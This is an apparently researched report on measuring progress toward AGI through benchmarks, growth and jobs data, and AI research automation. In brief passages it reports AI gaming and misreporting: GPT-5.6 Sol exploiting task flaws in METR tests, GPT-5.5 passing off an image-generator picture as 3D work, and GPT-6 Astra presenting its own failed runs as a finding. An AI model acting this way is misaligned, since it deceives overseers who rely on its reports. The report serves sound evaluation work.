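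In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Two equally good workers who tied 14% of the time would each score 57%, so the model was well past parity on these tasks. However, two expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time on the public tasks.

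Later results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's September 2026 model, lists scores on many tests of professional work but none on GDPval. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal version with longer assignments. That figure compares the two models with each other but not with people.

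The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adapted version of GDPval in which models compete with each other. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. With a gap that size, the newer model would win about 44% of their contests. It also took about half as many steps per task, so it may have scored lower because it did less work. Neither result measures how the best models of late 2026 compare with professionals.

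### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. The 240 projects come from the freelance site Upwork and include animations of a pair of earbuds, designs for an apartment's interior, and an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for particular instruments. On average, a project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost the client about $600. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

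In October 2025 the best agent, from the startup Manus, successfully completed 2.5% of freelance projects. No agent earned more than $1,810 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.3%, according to Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work*. The projects that agents completed therefore tended to be lower-paid.

The record score was 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November it was 41.3%, or 99 projects, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* ("Will AI take over all work from home?", 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set that record, and the next best model scored 21.3%. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the test with the data company Scale AI, says the score doubles every three months. The figures fit that pace, but it can't last because another four months of it would take the score to 100%.

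Some of the improvement came from giving the AI agents more time, software and feedback. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the software the work required. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticises their work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. These changes can't explain all of the improvement, because a model that had the longer time limit and more software before February still scored only about 4%.

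The judges have to be people who can use professional software. For one project, which required a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it, GPT-5.5 built a crude model and made an attractive picture with an image generator. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed this. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could track progress, but it would have given a false alarm to a planner with a 15% threshold.

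Cost matters too. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5, which set the July record, up to $150 of computing per project. Because most attempts failed, spending the full $150 on every attempt would have cost about $950 per accepted project, more than the $600 that clients paid on average. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would fall to about $360, not including pay for anyone checking which projects were acceptable.

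The Remote Labor Index covers a narrow range of remote work. Judges must be able to see or hear whether a project is good, so the selection leans towards design, video and audio. The index also leaves out client conversations and work that lasts months. An automation rate of 41% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 41% of remote jobs.

### A research group tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper treats this as a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise work of that standard from an employee. The unmet requirements may also include the hardest parts of the work.

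For example, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about what the models could do, and a manager who read only the report might have believed it.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer and older models. Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six reached the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

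Epoch's test is small, and its graders work for the organisation whose jobs are at stake. But they have a good reason to be accurate, since they want to use AI wherever it works. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. Automation will probably proceed this way in many offices, with AI taking over one task after another while the job title stays the same.

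### Why success at tasks can sit beside failure at jobs

The scores vary enormously with the kind of work and the rule for passing.

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One-day assignments with all the information supplied | An expert rates it at least as good as a professional's | 74% of comparisons (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects averaging 29 hours | A client would find it at least as good as a freelancer's | 41.3% of projects (November 2026) |
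| Epoch AI | Tasks its own staff do | It meets everything expected of an employee | No task, though 82% of requirements (November 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Projects of several weeks, with information scattered over thousands of files | It meets every requirement | 3% of tasks (June 2026) |

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis whose projects are built from emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data exports. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

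GDPval gives models the details of each task in advance. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is, and the models they tested did worse when given less context. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which puts models in a simulated workplace for up to eight hours. In one assignment the model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best model passed 12% of the tests overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

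Clients often don't know what to ask. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data to AI developers, includes a homeowner who moved out of her apartment in August 2024. She asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly answered that up to $250,000 of her gain would be untaxed on either date, but it didn't mention that she would lose this tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027. The answer might get full marks in an exam, but a tax adviser who left out the deadline would be doing a poor job.

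Small error rates also add up over a long project. If a project has 20 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time, unless it notices its mistakes. People make mistakes at that rate too, but an experienced worker catches many of them before the client sees the work. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own work to better human work suggests that they are still weak at catching their own mistakes.

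On the Remote Labor Index, AI models' success rates didn't fall as projects got longer. Models failed at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Planners therefore can't assume that AI will take over short jobs before long ones.

The lists of tasks behind these tests are also incomplete. A Stanford project interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and wrote 202 descriptions of what they do, 79 of which had no counterpart in O*NET, according to Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (2026). Benchmarks cover few of the tasks that are on the official list. Mercor, another company that supplies AI developers, found in *A benchmark map of the US economy* that the 29 benchmarks it had collected covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about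 5%. Testing AI on so small a sample does not measure whether it can do "most" work.

An AI system can save a lot of labour long before it can replace a worker. Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours, and checking the AI's attempt takes one. If half the attempts are good enough and the professional redoes the others, the average task takes

1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours,

which saves more than a third of the time. The arrangement saves time whenever the AI succeeds more than once in seven attempts. But the employer still needs somebody who can do the whole task and recognise a bad attempt. Brand and Burnham expect something similar even if AI gets nearly perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Workers would do less of the work by hand and spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

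Ethan Mollick defines AGI more narrowly in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 close to meeting this definition, and says the definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. So a system could meet his definition before it met the charter's.

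### Transformative AI and growth rates

Other definitions look at AI's effect on the economy rather than its performance on tests. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He did not specify a rate of economic growth.

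Karnofsky also gave examples of developments that would qualify, such as AI that could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the same cost as people. Fixing the year keeps the target from moving as AI gets closer to it. In 1800 about three-quarters of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2% do. Machines have taken over most of the work of 1800, but nobody would say that they now do most economically valuable work, because people moved to other jobs.

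In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the world economy grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold increase in the growth rate. The economy was growing by 2% to 3% a year in 2020, so a comparable change would mean growth of 20% to 30% a year.

Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so it is a capability criterion even though it is expressed in terms of economic growth. If governments kept such software out of hospitals and courts, growth might stay at 4% and the software would still count as transformative. An official would have to estimate what growth would have been without the restrictions, because the actual growth figures wouldn't show whether the software met the definition.

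Tom Davidson used observed growth as the measure in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), defining explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the output of the whole world. He thought this possible because of a feedback loop that operated for most of human history. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI that could replace workers would restore it, because companies could spend the extra output on more AI workers, including researchers.

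Nadella's 10% is much lower. He compared it to the industrial revolution when he proposed it in 2025, but Britain's economy grew by only about 1% to 2% a year in the decades around 1800. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1978, partly because it adopted technology that richer countries already had. The world economy has never sustained that rate.

The difference is easier to appreciate as a doubling time, the number of years the economy takes to double in size at a constant growth rate g:

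doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | Roughly the recent rate for the world |
| 10% | 7 years | Nadella |
| 20% | 3.8 years | The lower end of Cotra's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson, and the upper end of Cotra's range |

Ten years of 10% annual growth would make the economy 2.6 times as large, and ten years at 30% would make it almost 14 times as large. In late 2026 the world economy is growing much more slowly than either rate, so by these standards AGI has not arrived.

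### Why automating most work need not cause explosive growth

AI able to do most of the world's work would not necessarily cause enormous growth, because the work it can't do limits how much the economy can produce. Imagine a town where everybody buys the same basket of goods and services. Each basket takes ten hours of work, of which eight are office work and two are physical work and personal care. With 1,000 hours of labour available, the town produces 100 baskets.

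If AI does all the office work at no cost and the other work goes no faster, each basket needs only two hours of labour, so the town can produce 500 baskets, five times as many as before. Further improvements in the AI's office work can't raise output beyond that. Reaching 500 also requires every office worker to move to physical work and care. If none of them move, the town still has only 200 hours of that work available and produces 100 baskets, as before.

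If a share s of the work no longer takes any time and the rest does not speed up, output can rise by at most a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s).

| Share of work that becomes free | Largest possible output | Years of 30% growth this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 times as much | 2.7 |
| 80% | 5 times as much | 6.1 |
| 95% | 20 times as much | 11.4 |
| 99% | 100 times as much | 17.6 |

If "most" work means 51%, AI could satisfy the charter's definition while at most doubling this economy's output. A doubling spread over 20 years adds about 3.6 percentage points to annual growth. Added to the world's current 3%, that would still fall well short of Nadella's 10%. With 80% of the work automated, growth could reach 30% only if companies and workers reorganised the whole economy in about six years, and growth at that rate would end once they had finished.

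Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) make this point with more elaborate models in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth even when machines do almost everything else. As the automated goods become cheap, people spend more of their money on the rest. As farming became more productive, for example, food took up a much smaller share of household budgets.

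The fixed basket is a simplification. Real buyers can switch to things that AI makes cheaply, such as an AI tutor in place of a classroom, and this would raise the limit. The remaining 20% could also speed up if robots took over the physical work, and AI that automated AI research could bring those robots sooner. Davidson's 30% growth is therefore possible, but it requires AI to do nearly all work or to remove the bottlenecks very quickly. The charter's definition requires neither, so a planner should expect the two thresholds to be years apart and shouldn't use a forecast of one as a forecast of the other.

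### What the jobs data of 2026 can show

Employment could change well before growth does, and several studies published in 2026 looked for signs of this. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Chandar and Chen found no widespread job losses, but they did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount has shown no discernible fall.

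Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people fell in Canada too, but it also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian result matters because economists try to isolate the effect of AI by comparing jobs exposed to it with other jobs. Suppose hiring of young people falls by 20% in exposed jobs and by 15% in other jobs. A weak economy could account for the 15% in both groups, so only the remaining five percentage points could be due to AI. Someone who looked only at the exposed jobs would attribute the full 20% to AI.

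Even those five points might have another cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many software companies that had overhired during the pandemic started cutting back around the time ChatGPT came out. Programming is one of the most exposed occupations, so a slump in software would look much like an effect of AI. Comparing workers within the same company would help, but young programmers may still suffer more than older ones in an ordinary slump.

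"Exposed" also usually means that AI could do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* cites estimates that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office work. Actual use of Anthropic's Claude models was lower. The estimates also depend on the task lists. When the Stanford interviewers substituted their own lists, some occupations were rated more exposed and others less.

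Judging by these studies, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations exposed to it, at least in the United States and France, but nobody has shown how much of the fall it caused. The studies also don't show that AI can do young workers' jobs. A company might stop hiring juniors because AI helps its senior staff get more done, or because its managers expect AI to improve.

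It makes sense that hiring would change before headcount. A company with 1,000 employees that loses 100 a year must hire 100 to stay the same size. If it cuts hiring by 20%, it will have 980 employees after a year, a 2% fall that is easy to miss in national statistics. The French results fit this pattern, but they would look the same if the affected workers had found jobs in other occupations.

### Evidence that arrives late

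The main objection to impact criteria is that the data arrive too late to prepare. Patwardhan and colleagues call data on adoption and growth "lagging indicators", and developed GDPval partly to get earlier evidence. Suppose a government waits for a full year of 30% growth, then three months for the statistics, and then two years for new legislation. If growth continued at that rate, the economy would be about 2.3 times its original size by the time the law took effect.

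Growth figures can also overstate or understate AI's effect on the economy. The world economy grew by about 6% in 2021 because it was recovering from the pandemic. Spending on data centres counts towards output when companies build them, even if nobody later uses the AI. If a free chatbot replaces paid advice, measured output can fall even though people are no worse off.

One argument for defining AGI by its economic effects is that capability tests have so far predicted those effects poorly. If a government had decided that AGI would arrive when experts rated AI's work on GDPval as good as a professional's, it would have declared AGI by February 2026. In November unemployment was still close to 4%. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks because researchers need to grade them mechanically. This applies less to GDPval and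 the Remote Labor Index, which use human judges, but their tasks are still much better defined than most jobs.

The objection is decisive for anyone who has to prevent harm, because statistics only show harm after it has happened. It matters less to a labour ministry, which can pay benefits once job losses show up but needs an earlier signal to draft the law. That signal could come from a drop in hiring in occupations exposed to AI, or from trials in which employers give AI the same messy assignments as their staff and record how often someone has to redo the work. Hiring also falls in recessions, so the ministry would have to compare exposed occupations with others before concluding that AI was responsible.

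## AGI as working alone and automating AI research

Growth and employment figures reach planners late. Autonomy criteria instead measure how much work an AI system can finish without help. The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Many planners also watch how much AI research these systems can do on their own, because progress there could bring every other threshold closer.

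### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

METR first measures how long tasks take people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them.

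An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two is the same size as the step from eight hours to 16. The chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the formula that METR (2026) uses to read off the horizon at any success rate:

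horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the term in brackets is 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the term is 1/4. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an h of about 17.4 hours, and a β of 0.8 roughly fits its results. Its 80% horizon is therefore 17.4 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 3.1 hours. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be around three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

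The name misleads many readers. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a 17-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 17 hours. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

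### From seven months to four

In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this trend carried over to real software work, within five years AI would automate many tasks that take a person a month.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it was 131 days, and for those since 2024 it was 89. Part of the change came from the tasks, since the old set had given 165 days for the period since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account that draws on METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a slightly revised 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. It also lists these horizons:

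| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 is far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% but behind it at 80%, although the margins of error overlap. A company whose engineers check all the AI's work can use the 50% figure, but one that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the 80% figure or a stricter one.

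Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explored a simple explanation for the gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons. If an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, and its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For the models in the table, it is between a quarter and a tenth. They fail more of the short tasks than this explanation predicts and complete more of the long ones, so a manager can't assume that an agent will succeed at a task just because it is short.

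The doublings may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The record time horizon passed through that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, which may account for some of the apparent speed-up.

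Even so, forecasters who relied on the older trend underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the record to be around 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called this much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

### Where the measure breaks down

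METR now warns on its page that measurements "above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR timed people on just five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others.

To measure a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could help set an upper limit on its ability. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described the result as "at least 16 hours", and planners should read it that way too.

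A model's measured time horizon also depends on how cheating is scored. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often exploited flaws in a task instead of doing the work. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 if it left them out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. Whether the model met a 40-hour threshold would therefore depend on the scoring rule, which few planners would think to specify.

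In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. So the long time horizons apply mainly to work that a program can check.

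Results on real work are also much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google.

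These figures are not quite comparable with METR's, because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Researchers also tend to delegate harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But Naam's gap is more than thirtyfold, so the difference in human speed can't explain all of it. Completion rates at OpenAI have still risen since March, when its agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones.

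### When AI could finish a month-long task

If a horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for any longer horizon is

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. To reach that from 16 hours in April 2026, the horizon has to grow 10.4 times, which is about 3.4 doublings. That takes 663 days if each doubling takes 196 days, or 301 days if each takes 89. Starting from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, it takes about 5.8 doublings.

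| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | January 2028 | February 2027 |
| 80% | May 2029 | September 2027 |

The four dates span more than two years, although all are based on METR's data. A planner who reads that AI will do a month's work by a certain year should ask which doubling time and success rate the forecaster used.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that a steep trend makes forecast dates fairly robust to errors in measuring the starting point. If the true horizon were ten times shorter than the measured one, the forecast date would be 3.3 doublings later, which is about 21 months at the slow rate and ten at the fast one. An error of that size matters more to an agency with 12 months to prepare than to somebody asking whether a capability will arrive this decade.

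The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays fixed. It would shorten if AI sped up its own development, and lengthen if companies ran short of chips or of problems with checkable answers to train on.

### Why planners watch AI research

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI. If this speeds up progress, the next systems arrive sooner and may speed up research again. The full version of this loop is recursive self-improvement, which Casar wants Congress to ban. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario for recursive self-improvement, only computing power limits the pace.

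Suppose a regulator needs 24 months to write safety rules and expects AI to gain a dangerous ability in 36 months at the present pace of research. That leaves a year to spare. If AI doubles the pace of research after six months, the remaining 30 months of progress take 15, and the ability arrives in month 21, three months before the rules are ready.

The public may not see AI research being automated. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. They also run far more AI agents than their customers do. A planner who tests only public products could therefore miss the start of the acceleration in research, whereas one who waits for public evidence of changes in employment would only learn of them late.

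The loop can stall, though, because research has bottlenecks, like the wider economy. Researchers write code, but they also choose questions, design experiments, wait for chips to run them and interpret the results. OpenAI expects that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress, and that computing power may matter more as other constraints ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

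### Milestones on the way to an automated researcher

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divided the route into milestones with numerical conditions. Its 2025 forecasts also assumed that each milestone would speed up progress in AI methods by a specific factor, compared with people working without AI.

| Milestone | Condition | Assumed pace |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | With 5% of its computing power, a company can run 30 agents for every human research engineer, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer | 5 times |
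| Superhuman AI researcher | The same numbers and speed, but for the whole job of the best AI researcher, including choosing what to try | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Better than the best researcher by about twice the margin that separates the best from a typical one at the company | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | A comparable margin over the best people at virtually every cognitive task | 2,000 times |

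The conditions are precise, but an outsider couldn't check most of them. Only the company knows how many agents it could run on 5% of its chips, and "twice the margin" requires a scale for measuring research ability, which nobody has built. The multipliers come from the forecasters' judgement.

A later model from the group starts with an easier milestone, the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Managers can judge this without counting agents, and OpenAI has since asked its research staff a similar question. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a survey of 101 employees about what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.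 The question covered whole research teams, not only coders, but the result suggests that in late 2026 OpenAI's researchers valued the agents highly and were still some way from preferring them to all their colleagues.

In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI hoped to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI later said it had met the first goal on time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company defines such an intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days.

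The definition doesn't specify a success rate. A month after the announcement, OpenAI's agents were completing about a third of tasks that take four to eight hours, so they presumably failed most of those that take days. The claim can still be true, because "can carry out" doesn't mean "usually carries out". The 2028 goal is no more precise, and OpenAI will again decide whether it has been met. A government that wants to use the date should choose its own test well before then, such as an 80% success rate on week-long research projects that outsiders select.

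### What the companies have promised to do

The three leading American developers each publish a safety policy with thresholds for AI research. The table uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, but the numerical definition here comes from the 2025 version.

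| Company | Threshold | What it commits the company to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Dramatic acceleration": two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year | Stronger security under the 2025 policy; since 2026, mainly regular Risk Reports that must justify its conclusions |
| OpenAI, "High" | The same effect as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet its High standard |
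| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the risk is acceptable |
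| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Tighter security still, and a safety case |

All three companies measure against the past, which keeps the standard from rising as AI improves. They differ in how much warning their standards give. An AI system can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold through either an ability or an effect, but the effect appears late. At five times the 2024 pace, a company that waited three months to be sure would make as much progress while it waited as it would in 15 months at the 2024 rate.

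Each company also assesses its own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the leadership, which decides. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching a threshold, and its own governance bodies review the safety case.

Anthropic let METR, an outside organisation, review its reasoning. METR (2026) reports that the company's February 2026 judgement relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and that the company kept most of this evidence private. METR found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk. It said the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could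 greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. This objection is serious because acceleration shortens a planner's lead time whether or not people are still involved in the research.

### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude directed the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so it could classify far more than people could read, but human judges might not agree with the ratings. If newer models rate AI's contribution higher, the share could rise without any change in the work.

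The company also reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September. Earlier in the year, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had put the figure at 80%. These figures measure how much of the code Claude wrote, but not who decided what to build, whether the code was any good, or how much sooner the research was finished.

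AI's share of the code is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If coding takes 40% of the time on a research project and AI does all of it instantly, the project goes only 1.7 times as fast. The amount of code is a poor measure too, because code now takes so little effort to produce that engineers use it for things they would once have skipped. Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean its research was going 45 times as fast. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

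Whether AI can choose what to try next is a better sign of how far automation has gone. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had to pick the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This progress doesn't yet extend to every kind of research judgement, since METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed to evaluate AI.

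OpenAI's researchers still see a clear division of labour between people and agents. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users. Specialists in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some researchers who worked on initial training said they had developed ideas jointly with an agent. One of them believed people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

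### How much faster research has become

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. Anthropic gave METR about 15 interviews and data on unreleased models, computing power and staff surveys. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

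The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of it to AI, again with wide uncertainty. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano disagree. According to Naam, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

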